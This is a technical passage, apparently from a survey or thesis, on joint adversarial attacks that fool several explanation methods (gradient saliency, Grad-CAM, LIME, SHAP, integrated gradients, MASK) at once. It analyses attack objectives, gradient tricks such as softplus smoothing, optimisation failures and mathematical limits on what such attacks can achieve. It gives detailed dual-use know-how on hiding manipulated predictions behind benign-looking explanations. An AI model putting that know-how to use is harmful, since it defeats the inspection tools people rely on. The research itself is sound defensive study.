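A two-pixel image shows how much the two criteria can differ. Let the target be $(0.5, 0.5)$, so that both pixels matter equally. One method gives the map $(1, 0)$ and the other gives $(0, 1)$. Their mean is $(0.5, 0.5)$, so the attack on the average is perfect. Yet each method has a squared error of $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$, all of it due to the maps' spread around their mean. A defender could see that the maps completely contradict each other by comparing them, but not by looking only at their average.

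Rieger and Hansen used the identity to argue for averaging. They took $m$ to be a hypothetical true explanation, in which case the mean is at least as close to the truth as the methods are on average. If $m$ is instead the false explanation the attacker is targeting, the same algebra favours the attacker, because on any given image the mean is at least as close to that target as the methods are on average.

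The identity shows that fooling every method with a shared target also fools their average, but fooling the average does not guarantee that any individual method is fooled. Averaging could still work as a defence, because a mean of different methods might be harder to move than a single method's map. Only experiments can settle this, since the identity compares maps of the same image and does not determine how close to the target an attacker can bring the mean within the budget.

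It also shows how an attacker could control the disagreement left behind, by minimising

$$\|\bar h - m\|^2 + \mu\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\|h_k - \bar h\|^2 .$$

With $\mu = 0$, the loss depends only on the mean. With $\mu = 1$, it equals the average error of the individual methods, and values above 1 put more emphasis on agreement. If both terms reach zero, every method shows the target, so fooling a defender who displays the mean and checks the spread requires nearly as much as fooling one who inspects every map.

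The identity holds for weighted averages such as the one in *MESD* if the same weights appear in all three terms. If the methods have different targets, it holds for the errors $h_k - m_k$, so when every method meets its target, the mean map still matches the mean of the targets. The identity depends on squared error. With the L1 distance, the mean map is still no further from a shared target than the methods' maps are on average, but the difference between these two distances no longer equals the spread.

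An attacker can also gain more from disagreement between methods when scores can be negative. If all scores are zero or positive, the mean is zero at a pixel only when every method scores it zero, so an attacker must hide a feature from every method to hide it completely. Adding a false bright patch is easier because a single method can supply it, though that method contributes only $1/K$ of the total score. With signed scores, a feature can disappear from the mean even if every method marks it as important. For example, if one method gives two features the scores $(0.4, 0.6)$ and another gives them $(-0.4, 0.6)$, the mean is $(0, 0.6)$. *MESD* keeps the signs when it normalises the maps, so scores can cancel in this way in its average.

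Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, proposed a second aggregate, AGG-Var, that penalises disagreement between methods. It divides each pixel's mean score by the standard deviation of the methods' scores at that pixel, plus a constant that keeps the division stable. They set the constant to ten times the average standard deviation, which makes the penalty mild, so a pixel with average disagreement is only about 9 per cent dimmer than one on which all the methods agree. An attacker could therefore leave the methods disagreeing considerably without changing the aggregate map much. They did not test AGG-Var against attacks, since a loss with the explanation maps in both the numerator and the denominator is awkward to optimise.

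### Choosing the targets

The simplest target is a drawn picture, such as the random bright patch that Zhang and colleagues used. In a joint attack, every method can share the same drawing, and the identity above then applies directly. But gradient saliency usually gives a grainy map and CAM a coarse one, so a defender who knows the methods might find identical clean-edged patches suspicious. A drawing can also specify only part of the map. In one attack, Rieger and Hansen targeted a blank square in the centre and did not constrain the scores elsewhere.

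An attacker who wants to change the prediction can use the benign maps as targets, setting $m_k = h_k(x)$, the map that method $k$ gives for the untouched image. These targets preserve the usual disagreements between methods, so an image that matches them all would pass any consistency check that the original passed. The search also starts with every explanation loss at zero, and the difficulty is to change the prediction without disturbing the maps. If the attacker wants to keep the prediction, benign maps are pointless as targets because the untouched image already matches them.

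*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) applies this kind of attack to signals such as heart recordings instead of images, changing the predicted class while keeping the explanation looking original. It worked against two methods that learn masks and, with a less close match to the original explanation, against integrated gradients. The results are separate for each method, so they do not show that one altered signal could preserve all three explanations.

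The attacker can also use the maps of another image as targets, setting $m_k = h_k(\hat x)$ for every method, where $\hat x$ is a photograph of something else. Unlike drawn targets, these have at least one input that is certain to produce them all together, $\hat x$ itself. That input normally lies far outside the budget, so there may still be no permitted image that produces them. If the attacker takes each method's target from a different photograph, it is no longer certain that any input produces them all.

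Zhang and colleagues used borrowed maps against one method at a time. They made the model assign an image to a wrong class while its map imitated that of a photograph from a third class. The attack produced the wrong prediction every time for all four methods, which suggests that the map need not match the predicted label. Rieger and Hansen used a borrowed map as the target for the average of several methods' maps, which requires only that the average match the target.

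### One change for many inputs

All the objectives so far compute a new change for every image. A universal perturbation is a single change $\delta$ that the attacker computes once and adds to many images, including ones the attacker has not seen. For $N$ training images and $K$ methods, the joint objective becomes

$$\min_{\delta}\; \sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\ell_{\mathrm{prd}}(f(x_n + \delta), c_n) + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k\,\|h_k(x_n + \delta) - m_{k,n}\|^2\Big],$$

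subject to a limit on the size of $\delta$, where $c_n$ is the class the attacker wants for image $n$. It has $N(K+1)$ losses and only one change with which to lower them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues apply their min-max formulation to universal perturbations as well, with the largest loss taken over the images, though their losses concern only the prediction.

Ning, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations*, built the version with one explanation method. Their "joint" refers to the classifier and one method, so it is not a joint attack on several methods. They train a generator network to turn random noise into a perturbation that makes the classifier err on most images but keeps each image's benign map. The loss is

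$$\max\{\ell_{\mathrm{cls}}, \delta_0\} + \lambda\,\ell_{\mathrm{int}},$$

where $\ell_{\mathrm{cls}}$ measures how far the classifier is from being fooled, $\ell_{\mathrm{int}}$ is the change in the map, and $\delta_0$ is a fixed floor. Once the classifier loss falls below the floor, lowering it further brings no benefit, and the training concentrates on the map.

The attack was tested separately on CAM, Grad-CAM and RTS. On ImageNet with DenseNet-121, the version with a ResNet-style generator changed the prediction for about 77 per cent of images, much the same as two universal attacks that ignored explanations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the highlighted areas before and after the attack was 0.63 for CAM, 0.51 for Grad-CAM and 0.74 for RTS. The better of the other two attacks scored 0.59, 0.46 and 0.68. The explanation loss therefore raised the overlap by only 0.04 to 0.06,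 and much of the similarity was there without it. The attack was not tested on several methods at once, which would require the same perturbation to satisfy more targets on every image.

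## Computing gradients through different explanation methods

A search that follows the gradient of the joint loss needs the derivative of every map with respect to every input value. For method $k$, the gradient of the explanation loss is

$$\nabla_x e_k(x) = 2\,J_k(x)^\top\big(h_k(x) - m_k\big),$$

where each entry of the matrix $J_k$ is the derivative of one map score with respect to one input value. The bracket is the remaining error, which is easy to compute. The matrix is harder. Depending on the method, it can be zero almost everywhere, vary with random samples or depend on the solution of another optimisation problem. A joint attack adds up the gradients for all the methods before each step, so trouble with one method can hold back the others.

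### Gradient maps and vanishing second derivatives

Gradient saliency is a derivative, so its $J_k$ consists of second derivatives. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces that meet at kinks. Within a piece, the gradient is constant and all the second derivatives are zero. The saliency map changes only by jumping when the input crosses a kink. The second derivatives on one piece give the attacker no information about where the nearest kinks are or what the map looks like beyond them.

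Zhang and colleagues describe this matrix as all-zero and give that as the reason they found the plain attack on gradient saliency ineffective. The matrix is exactly zero for the class scores, but their maps are gradients of the class probability, which the network computes by passing the scores through one more smooth function, so a little curvature remains. This curvature doesn't help the attacker much, because within one linear piece the map is built from a mixture of 1,000 fixed patterns, one for each ImageNet class, and the attacker can change only the proportions.

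Gradient times input has a less obvious version of the same problem. If $g_i$ is the gradient at pixel $i$, the derivative of $x_i g_i$ with respect to $x_i$ is $g_i$ plus a second-derivative term. That term vanishes but $g_i$ does not, so the software returns a normal-looking gradient. This gradient captures only how a pixel's own brightness changes its own score, by at most $\epsilon|g_i|$, and misses the changes that come from crossing kinks. Integrated gradients has the same defect because it also multiplies a gradient by a pixel difference.

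The usual remedy is to round off the kinks. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced every ReLU with softplus,

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big),$$

whose slope rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At $\beta = 10$, its second derivative is 2.5 at zero and still 0.07 at $z = 0.5$, so units some way from their kinks contribute to the gradient. At $\beta = 100$, softplus is much closer to ReLU, but its second derivative at $z = 0.5$ is only about $2 \times 10^{-20}$, and most units drop out again. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore raised $\beta$ from 10 to 100 during the search, multiplying it by the same factor at each step. This gave slightly better results, though they call it inessential.

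Zhang and colleagues kept ReLU and replaced only its slope during back-propagation, with the function

$$h(z) = \begin{cases} 1 + z/\sqrt{z^2 + \tau} & z < 0 \\ z/\sqrt{z^2 + \tau} & z \ge 0 \end{cases} \qquad \tau = 10^{-4}.$$

The function $h$ drops from 1 to 0 at $z = 0$, but its slope is positive on both sides of the drop. The slope fades much more slowly than the second derivative of a sharp softplus, and is still 0.0008 at $z = 0.5$. Against gradient saliency, $h$ significantly outperformed both the true ReLU slope and the sigmoid, which is the slope of softplus with $\beta = 1$.

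An image tuned on a smoothed network must still work on the original ReLU network. Dombrowski and colleagues checked this by computing the final maps with the original network, as did Rieger and Hansen. The two networks can differ considerably. On DenseNet-121, softplus maps at low $\beta$ did not resemble the ReLU maps, so Dombrowski and colleagues used $\beta$ values from 30 to 300. DenseNet-121 was the deepest of their four networks, and small errors at each layer may have built up.

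Dombrowski and colleagues note that at small $\beta$ the gradient saliency map becomes more similar to the maps from LRP, Guided Backpropagation and pattern attribution. A joint attack that searches on a heavily smoothed network could therefore appear to bring several methods into agreement when they still disagree on the original network.

LRP mostly avoids the problem because its rules use weights and activations and do not explicitly depend on the second derivative of ReLU. Dombrowski and colleagues raised $\beta$ for every method except LRP, where it gave no speed-up. The attack on X-Ensemble left out the LRP detector because second derivatives were unavailable, but these results suggest that the obstacle was the implementation, not LRP itself.

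Attacking SmoothGrad still requires extra smoothing, even though its average over all possible noise varies smoothly with the image. In practice, the attacker differentiates a finite number of noisy copies. Each copy lies on a linear piece where the derivative of its gradient map is zero, so the average of those derivatives is zero too. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore used softplus in their attack on SmoothGrad as well.

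### Activation maps and learned masks

CAM is the easiest of these methods to attack. Its weights are fixed, so the map is the output of an ordinary network made up of the classifier up to the last convolutional layer, followed by one linear layer. An attack on the map therefore needs only first derivatives, like an attack on the prediction.

Grad-CAM computes its channel weights from gradients, and the derivative of those weights is zero almost everywhere. The activations they multiply still have useful derivatives, so the attacker can treat the weights as constants at each step. Zhang and colleagues used this approximation in an attack on Grad-CAM that changed every prediction and left the maps at an average L1 distance of 0.07 from the originals, compared with 0.22 for an attack that ignored explanations. But Grad-CAM also sets negative totals to zero at the end, so the map is flat wherever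 the total is below zero, and the attacker can't use the gradient to brighten that region.

RTS runs an encoder and then a masking network. Both are differentiable, yet the plain attack often failed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the encoder's large role in shaping the map, which makes the error in the final mask too weak a guide. They added a loss term,

$$\ell_{\mathrm{enc}}\big(\mathrm{enc}(x'), \mathrm{enc}(c_t)\big),$$

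which measures how far the encoder's output for the changed image is from its output for the attacker's class $c_t$. An attacker may thus need to steer a method's inner layers as well as its output. In a joint attack, this term would compete with the other methods' losses even though nobody ever looks at the encoder's output.

### The nested attack on MASK

MASK has no fixed sequence of layers to differentiate through, because it finds each map $m$ by minimising a loss $\ell_{\mathrm{map}}(m; x)$. The attacker therefore has one optimisation problem inside another:

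$$\min_{x'}\; \ell_{\mathrm{adv}}\big(x', m_*(x')\big) \quad\text{where}\quad m_*(x') = \arg\min_m\, \ell_{\mathrm{map}}(m; x').$$

Here $\ell_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the prediction loss plus the weighted explanation loss. Solving the inner problem afresh after every small change to the image would be very slow. There is an exact formula for the direction in which the image should change to bring the finished map closer to its target $m_t$. Up to a constant factor, it is the negative of the gradient

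$$-\nabla_{xm}\ell_{\mathrm{map}}\,\big(\nabla^2_m \ell_{\mathrm{map}}\big)^{-1}(m_* - m_t).$$

But this requires inverting a matrix with one row for every value in the map. The derivation also assumes a smooth loss with a single well-defined minimum nearby. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real networks do not strictly meet the smoothness condition.

They used an approximation that improves the map and the image in turn:

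1. Start from the original image and the map that MASK gives for it.
2. Hold the image fixed and improve the map with a few steps of gradient descent on $\ell_{\mathrm{map}}$. The experiments used four.
3. Write down a lookahead map, $m - \xi\,\nabla_m \ell_{\mathrm{map}}(m; x')$, which is where one more step of size $\xi$ would take the map.
4. Change the image to lower the prediction loss. Then change it again to bring the lookahead map closer to the target, using a binary search to find the largest step that keeps the model's confidence in the wrong class above a threshold.
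5. Repeat from step 2. Every 50 rounds, discard the running map, run MASK in full on the current image and continue from the result.

The lookahead in step 3 makes the attack possible because the lookahead map depends on the image through $\nabla_m \ell_{\mathrm{map}}$. If the attacker held $m$ fixed while changing the image, the explanation loss $\|m - m_t\|^2$ would not depend on the image, and its gradient with respect to the image would be zero. The full run in step 5 corrects for drift. Without it, the attacker's estimate of the map could match the target while the map MASK actually produces does not.

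With 1,000 rounds, the attack changed the prediction for 98 per cent of images on ResNet-50 and 96 per cent on DenseNet-169. The attacks on the other three methods changed it for every image, so the approximation lowered the success rate only slightly. However, each of these attacks targeted only one explanation method. In a joint attack, the other methods' losses would also change the image, and the running map stays accurate only while the image changes slowly. A step size that works for CAM alone could therefore leave the map out of date.

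### Explanations built from random samples

LIME and SHAP cause a different difficulty. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, describe a version of both methods that sets random entries of the input to zero and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs. With a plain least-squares fit, the explanation has a closed form,

$$w = (Z^\top \Pi Z)^{-1} Z^\top \Pi\, y, \qquad y_i = f(x \odot z_i),$$

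where each row $z_i$ of $Z$ is a random mask of zeros and ones and $\Pi$ holds the weights of the samples. If those weights depend only on the masks, the image enters only through the outputs $y$. An attacker with full access then needs only first derivatives of the network, so in this respect LIME is easier to attack than gradient saliency.

But the defender will draw different masks. Warnecke and colleagues ran each method several times on the same inputs and measured how many of the top features recurred. The table gives their results for two Android malware detectors and the computing time per explanation on an ordinary processor. Drebin+ uses features such as an app's permissions, and DAMD reads the app's code directly. They compared the top 10 features for Drebin+ and the top 50 for DAMD.

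| Method | Overlap between runs, Drebin+ | Overlap between runs, DAMD | Seconds, Drebin+ | Seconds, DAMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0081 | 0.011 |
| LRP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0084 | 0.013 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| LIME | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.031 | 0.74 |
| SHAP | 0.26 | 0.01 | 9.1 | 4.5 |

On DAMD, two LIME explanations of the same app shared on average only two of their top 50 features. LIME had only 500 samples to work with, while apps in DAMD can have hundreds of thousands of features, so its results should be steadier on an image divided into a few dozen regions. Even then, an input tuned against one set of masks may fail against another.

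For randomised classifiers, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, recommend averaging the loss over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation. It works for sampled explanations too, but slowly, because halving the typical error in the gradient takes four times as many draws. Randomness also puts a floor under the explanation loss. If $\hat h$ is the map from one random draw, then

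$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat h - m\|^2 = \|\mathbb{E}\,\hat h - m\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat h - \mathbb{E}\,\hat h\|^2.$$

The last term measures how much the map varies between runs. This error remains even if an attack makes the average map match the target exactly, and only the defender can reduce it, by drawing more samples for each explanation.

A black-box attacker has to estimate the gradient from outputs alone. A common estimate moves the input a small distance $\sigma$ forwards and backwards along a random direction $u$ and compares the losses:

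$$\frac{L(x + \sigma u) - L(x - \sigma u)}{2\sigma}\,u,$$

averaged over many directions. If LIME uses 500 samples, each direction takes two explanations and so 1,000 calls to the model. With 50 directions per step and 1,000 steps, the attack would need 50 million calls. The division by $2\sigma$ also magnifies any difference that comes from the random masks. Reusing the same masks for both losses would cancel much of this noise, but an attacker who sees only the defender's finished explanations cannot do that.

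Baniecki and Biecek distinguish attacks specific to neural networks from those that work on any model. Estimating gradients from queries works on any model, and an attacker could use it for every method in a joint attack, though this would take a great many queries. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) mentions one attack by Abdukhamidov and colleagues that changes predictions without gradients and leaves the explanations largely unchanged. The best-known attack on the two sampled methods, introduced in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), is little help here because it alters the model rather than the input.

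SHAP can also produce a map that contains no information. Warnecke and colleagues got a score of zero for every feature of one harmless Drebin+ app, because none of the random changes made the model classify it as malicious. Small changes to such an input would usually leave every score at zero, so an attacker would have no gradient to estimate.

### Computing cost

The defender computes each map once, but the attacker has to compute it at every step of the search. Rieger and Hansen left integrated gradients out of their average because it took about thirty times as much computation as the other methods. They excluded SmoothGrad for the same reason, and Grad-CAM because they wanted methods that earlier work had shown to be vulnerable. That left gradient saliency, Guided Backpropagation and LRP, each of which takes a single backward pass. If each of these takes one unit of computation per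 step, adding integrated gradients would raise the total from 3 units to 33. Their results therefore concern an average of three closely related methods that take little computation.

Integrated gradients takes a lot of computation to attack, but doing so is quite feasible. Dombrowski and colleagues approximated its integral with 30 gradient evaluations per step and ran the search for 500 steps, or 15,000 evaluations in total. This was about ten times the computation of their attack on gradient saliency, which ran for 1,500 steps with one evaluation each. SmoothGrad multiplies the computation by the number of noisy copies it uses.

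At the speeds in the table, computing 1,500 explanations of one Drebin+ input would take 12 seconds with gradient saliency and almost four hours with SHAP. The SHAP figure doesn't include the time to create and classify the altered copies, or any repetition to reduce noise. An attacker can save time by using fewer samples during the search, but then has to check the result at the defender's settings.

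### How a joint search fails when a solution exists

An attack can fail to find a successful input even when one exists within the perturbation budget. Pintor and colleagues sort such optimisation failures into six types for attacks on classifiers, and most have a counterpart in joint attacks. These failures are harder to notice in a joint attack because the total loss combines the prediction loss with one loss per explanation method, so an attacker has to plot each loss separately to see them.

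When a method returns no useful gradient, its loss stays flat from the first step or fluctuates without a trend as the other losses push the image across kinks. The total loss can still fall steadily. For classifiers, Pintor and colleagues detect this failure by checking whether the input gradient is zero or produces an error. In a joint attack, the other terms keep the total gradient nonzero, so the attacker has to check each term separately. This would still miss the problem with gradient times input, whose gradient is incomplete but not zero. Its loss would dip slightly and then level off. A loss can also stay flat when the method's gradient is sound but a much larger loss dominates every step.

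Noise from a sampled method produces a jagged loss curve with no clear trend. If the attacker reuses one set of random masks, the loss falls smoothly, then jumps when the masks change. Noise from one method can also stall every loss, because the usual update keeps only the sign of the summed gradient, and a large noisy term makes that sign nearly random at many pixels. To detect instability, Pintor and colleagues compare the loss at an input with its value at 100 random points within a distance of 0.001, and raise a warning if it differs by 10 per cent or more on average.

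Choosing a step size is difficult because all the methods share one image. Dombrowski and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0002 for LRP, 0.001 for gradient saliency and 0.005 for integrated gradients, a 25-fold range. At the largest rate, the LRP loss might oscillate without settling, and at the smallest, the integrated-gradients loss might fall too slowly to reach its target. Rieger and Hansen attacked their average of explanations at 0.001, five times the rate that Dombrowski and colleagues used for LRP alone. That rate may still have been suitable, because averaging also changes the size of the gradient, but a rate tuned for one method may not suit the others in the average.

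If a search stops too early, the loss is still falling at the last step. Pintor and colleagues track the lowest loss so far and consider a search unfinished if the final 10 steps contributed at least 1 per cent of the total fall. They mention two evaluations of defences that ran only 7 and 10 steps, compared with the 800 to 1,200 that Zhang and colleagues used for ADV2. A joint attack can be unfinished even when the total loss has levelled off, because one method's loss may still be falling while another's rises by the same amount.

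Pintor and colleagues found that the standard attack in four widely used software libraries returned the last input it reached, even if an earlier one had succeeded. In a joint attack, the attacker has to test each input against the actual success criterion during the search, because keeping the input with the lowest total loss is not enough.

When the search replaces ReLU with softplus to smooth the network, the losses can reach their targets on the softplus network but remain high on the original ReLU network, so the attack fails. Plotting the losses on both networks shows this gap, and raising $\beta$ towards the end of the search should narrow it.

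When an attack settles in a poor local minimum, its losses fall smoothly and then level off above the tolerance. A joint attack can also get stuck where a single-method attack would not, because the gradients of two explanation losses are equal and opposite. A small step could still lower either loss alone, but no small step lowers their sum. Restarting from other points or using a different loss may help. Zhang and colleagues began with 400 steps on the prediction loss alone, because starting with both the prediction and explanation losses was often inefficient.

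The same plateau appears when no input within the budget can produce all the target maps, so the curve alone cannot show whether the attack is stuck in a poor local minimum or the target is infeasible. Pintor and colleagues can check attacks on classifiers by removing the budget and seeing whether they still fail, since images of every class exist. For a joint attack, removing the budget guarantees that a solution exists only if the target maps are known to occur together, for instance because they are all maps of one real image.

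## When the chosen targets contradict each other

A set of target maps is infeasible if no input within the perturbation budget can produce all of them. For example, if gradient times input and integrated gradients always agree on a model, an attacker cannot make them show different pictures, and more steps, new starting points or better gradients will not help. Targets can be infeasible because the methods' formulas link their maps, or because the maps contain more numbers than the attacker can control. A target can also conflict with the prediction the attacker wants, or be too far away to reach within the budget.

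### A model with two features

The function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ has gradient $(x_2, x_1)$, so gradient times input gives $(x_1x_2,\, x_1x_2)$. For integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, the average gradient along the path is $(x_2/2,\, x_1/2)$, and multiplying by the input gives $(x_1x_2/2,\, x_1x_2/2)$.

| | Input (1, 2) | Input (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
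| Gradient times input | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Integrated gradients from zero | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Moving the input from (1, 2) to (2, 1) swaps the two scores in the gradient map and keeps the output at 2. The other two maps depend only on the product $x_1x_2$, so they don't change as long as the output stays the same. An attacker cannot make the gradient times input map equal (3, 1), however far they move the input, because its two scores are equal at every input.

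Two targets can contradict each other even if each is reachable alone. Gradient times input gives (2, 2) when the output is 2, and integrated gradients gives (2, 2) when the output is 4. No input produces both maps, because gradient times input is always twice integrated gradients. The conflict disappears if the defender normalises each map to sum to one, because both methods then give (0.5, 0.5) everywhere. Whether a set of targets is feasible therefore depends partly on how the defender scales the maps.

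The attacker has more freedom with the gradient map, but the product of the map's two scores always equals the output. With the output held at 2, the attacker can reach $(\sqrt2, \sqrt2)$ but not (1.5, 1.5), whose product is 2.25.

The swap also requires a change of 1 in each feature. With a budget of 0.1 per feature and the output held at 2, the attacker can get no closer than (1.05, 1.9), where the gradient map is (1.9, 1.05). The curvature theorem of Dombrowski and colleagues gives a similar limit. The curve $x_1x_2 = 2$ bends most at $(\sqrt2, \sqrt2)$, where its curvature is 0.5. The swap changes the unit-length gradient by 0.63, so the attacker must travel at least 1.26 along the curve, and the actual distance is 1.44. In a real network, a small budget may restrict the attacker much less. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that two nearly identical images can be far apart along a strongly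 curved surface of constant output, in which case their maps can differ drastically.

### Methods with linked maps

The fixed ratio between gradient times input and integrated gradients holds for many other models. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove it for any model in which scaling the input by a positive number $\alpha$ scales the output by $\alpha^k$, with $k \ge 1$. The gradient at $\alpha x$ is then $\alpha^{k-1}$ times the gradient at $x$, and integrating from 0 to 1 gives

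$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \frac{1}{k}\, x_i\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

for a baseline of zero. The two-feature model has $k = 2$. A ReLU network has $k = 1$ if its layers have no bias terms, the constants that a layer adds before its non-linearity, and the two maps are then identical. Hesse and colleagues wanted a cheap way to compute integrated gradients during training, and they found that removing the biases from ordinary networks cost surprisingly little accuracy. A defender who runs both methods on such a network displays the same map twice.

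Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, found more of these links. They studied $\epsilon$-LRP, a version of LRP that starts from the class score and counts both negative and positive contributions. In a network whose only non-linearities are ReLUs, it gives the same map as gradient times input, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that keeps the division stable. If the network also has no biases, DeepLIFT with a zero baseline gives that map too. An attacker targeting gradient times input, integrated gradients, $\epsilon$-LRP and DeepLIFT on a bias-free ReLU network can therefore choose only one target map for all four. In networks with biases, Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually approximated integrated gradients well, especially on simple models, so very different targets for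 those two are likely to fail. These identities do not cover the positive-weight LRP rule that Dombrowski and colleagues attacked.

Gradient saliency scores each pixel value $x'_i$ of the changed image by its gradient $g_i$, while gradient times input scores it by $x'_i g_i$. Dividing the second score by the first gives $x'_i$, so the two targets together determine the image wherever the gradient is not zero. The budget keeps $x'_i$ within $\epsilon$ of the original value $x_i$, so the gradient times input score must lie within $\epsilon|g_i|$ of $x_i g_i$. For a pixel value of 0.8 and a budget of 0.03, it must be between 0.77 and 0.83 times the gradient. An attacker therefore cannot make gradient saliency highlight a dog's head while gradient times input highlights its equally bright tail.

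With a single layer, even one method leaves the attacker little choice. *Concise Explanations* has an exact formula for a network that applies one non-linearity to a weighted sum of its inputs. As *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) shows, the integrated-gradients map with baseline $u$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}(x) = \big[f(x) - f(u)\big]\,\frac{(x-u)\odot w}{(x-u)\cdot w},$$

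where $w$ holds the weights. The fraction sets the shape of the map, and the change in output only scales it. To alter the shape, the attacker has to change the pixel values, and each entry of $(x-u)\odot w$ can move by at most $\epsilon|w_i|$. Deeper networks combine many units with different weights, which gives the attacker far more room.

### Counting constraints

By a rough count, matching just a few maps can use up the attacker's freedom to change the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values that the attacker can change. A map with one score per pixel has 50,176 entries, so matching it exactly means satisfying 50,176 equations. Three such maps give 150,528 equations, the same as the number of values the attacker can change. A Grad-CAM map on a 14 by 14 grid adds 196 equations, and holding all 1,000 ImageNet class scores at fixed values adds 1,000.

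The Grad-CAM map counts as 196 entries even if the software enlarges it to the size of the photograph, because interpolation fills in the remaining pixels. For the same reason, no image can make Grad-CAM show fine, sharp-edged lettering.

Linearising the maps makes the count more precise. For a small change $\delta$, each map is approximately $h_k(x) + J_k\delta$, where $J_k$ is the matrix of derivatives that the attacker already needs for the search. Stacking the matrices and targets for all the methods gives

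$$J\,\delta = m - h(x).$$

The matrix $J$ has one column for each of the $d$ input values and one row for each of the $N$ map entries. The possible changes $J\delta$ form a space of at most $d$ dimensions. If $N$ is larger than $d$, most targets lie outside that space. If $N$ is no larger than $d$ and the rows are independent, some $\delta$ solves the equations, but it may exceed the budget.

For the two-feature model at (1, 2), the rows of $J$ are (0, 1) and (1, 0) for the gradient, (2, 1) twice for gradient times input, and (1, 0.5) twice for integrated gradients. Holding the output fixed requires $2\delta_1 + \delta_2 = 0$, so the attacker can move only along $(1, -2)$. The four rows for gradient times input and integrated gradients all give zero in that direction, so only the gradient map changes. Repeated rows like these make the system unsolvable if their targets conflict, but are otherwise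 harmless. For linked methods, the count therefore overstates the difficulty of compatible targets and does not reveal contradictions.

The linear system is only a heuristic because it describes small changes around one image, while a search takes hundreds of steps and $J$ changes at each one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, notes that raw gradient saliency is not continuous in practice. On a ReLU network, $J_k$ is zero for the gradient of a class score, so the linear system would rule out any change to that map, yet Dombrowski and colleagues altered such maps to resemble chosen pictures.

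An attacker also needs far less than an exact match. A ReLU network has a finite number of linear pieces, so the gradient of a class score can take only finitely many values, and a hand-drawn target is almost certainly not one of them. An exact attack on gradient saliency would therefore almost certainly fail even if the defender used no other method. The successful attacks on gradient saliency produced only close matches.

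The linear system gives a rough estimate of the error that remains when there are too many equations. If the required change $m - h(x)$ points in a random direction, $J$ has rank $d$, and the size of $\delta$ is unlimited, the best solution leaves on average a fraction $1 - d/N$ of the squared error. For four full-resolution maps, which have 200,704 entries, that fraction is a quarter. For three full-resolution maps and the small Grad-CAM map, it is only 0.13 per cent. This small total can be misleading, because the attacker could get the same figure by matching the three large maps perfectly and missing the Grad-CAM target altogether.

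Most pictures an attacker would choose are also much simpler than a list of 50,176 unrelated numbers. If a viewer judges the maps only by the average score in each 16 by 16 block of pixels, each map imposes 196 conditions, and it would take 768 maps to reach 150,528 conditions. The number of conditions alone is therefore unlikely to stop an approximate attack on three or four methods. An attack can still fail when there are few conditions. Gradient times input on the two-feature model has two entries and two unknowns, but the entries are always equal, so the attacker cannot reach a target whose entries differ.

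### Conflict with the prediction

Changing the prediction can require changing the map, which is a problem for an attacker who wants to preserve it. Zhang and colleagues examined this conflict to explain why, of the four methods they attacked with ADV2, gradient saliency showed the least overlap between the original and attacked maps. They proved a result for integrated gradients with two classes, where $f(x)$ is the probability of the positive class and the attacker changes a negative input $x$ into a positive one $x'$. Their Proposition 1 is

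$$f(x') - f(x) \;\le\; \|\Delta m\|_1, \qquad \Delta m_i = (x'_i - x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(tx' + (1-t)x\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt .$$

By completeness, the entries of $\Delta m$ sum to $f(x') - f(x)$, so their absolute values sum to at least that much. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a confident wrong prediction requires a large difference between the original and attacked maps, which they call "a fundamental conflict".

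$\Delta m$ is the integrated-gradients map of $x'$ with the untouched input $x$ as the baseline. A defender would normally use one fixed baseline for both inputs, so $\Delta m$ is not the difference between the two maps a defender would display. Zhang and colleagues used it as a surrogate because they found that difference hard to quantify. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019), which proposes a training method, also integrates along a path between two inputs to attribute the change in output.

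The surrogate can differ greatly from what a user sees. In the two-feature model, moving from (1, 2) to (2, 1) gives $\Delta m = (1.5, -1.5)$, with an L1 size of 3. But the ordinary map, with zero as the baseline, is (1, 1) at both inputs, so the user sees no change.

Completeness gives a direct bound without the surrogate. Let $m(x)$ be the map of a complete method for class $c$, with the same baseline $b$ before and after the attack. The scores sum to $f_c(x) - f_c(b)$ for the original input and $f_c(x') - f_c(b)$ for the changed one. Subtracting removes the baseline output, so

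$$\sum_i \big(m_i(x') - m_i(x)\big) = f_c(x') - f_c(x), \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \|m(x') - m(x)\|_1 \;\ge\; |f_c(x') - f_c(x)| .$$

If the score for a class falls from 9 to 3, the map for that class must change by at least 6 in total, whatever the budget.

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, use this argument for two classes together. They note that it applies to CAM as well, because the CAM scores for a class add up to the class score. Write $m^y$ for the map of the original class $y$ and $m^{y'}$ for the map of the wrong class $y'$. After a successful attack, the score for $y'$ is at least as high as the score for $y$. Adding the bounds for the two classes then gives

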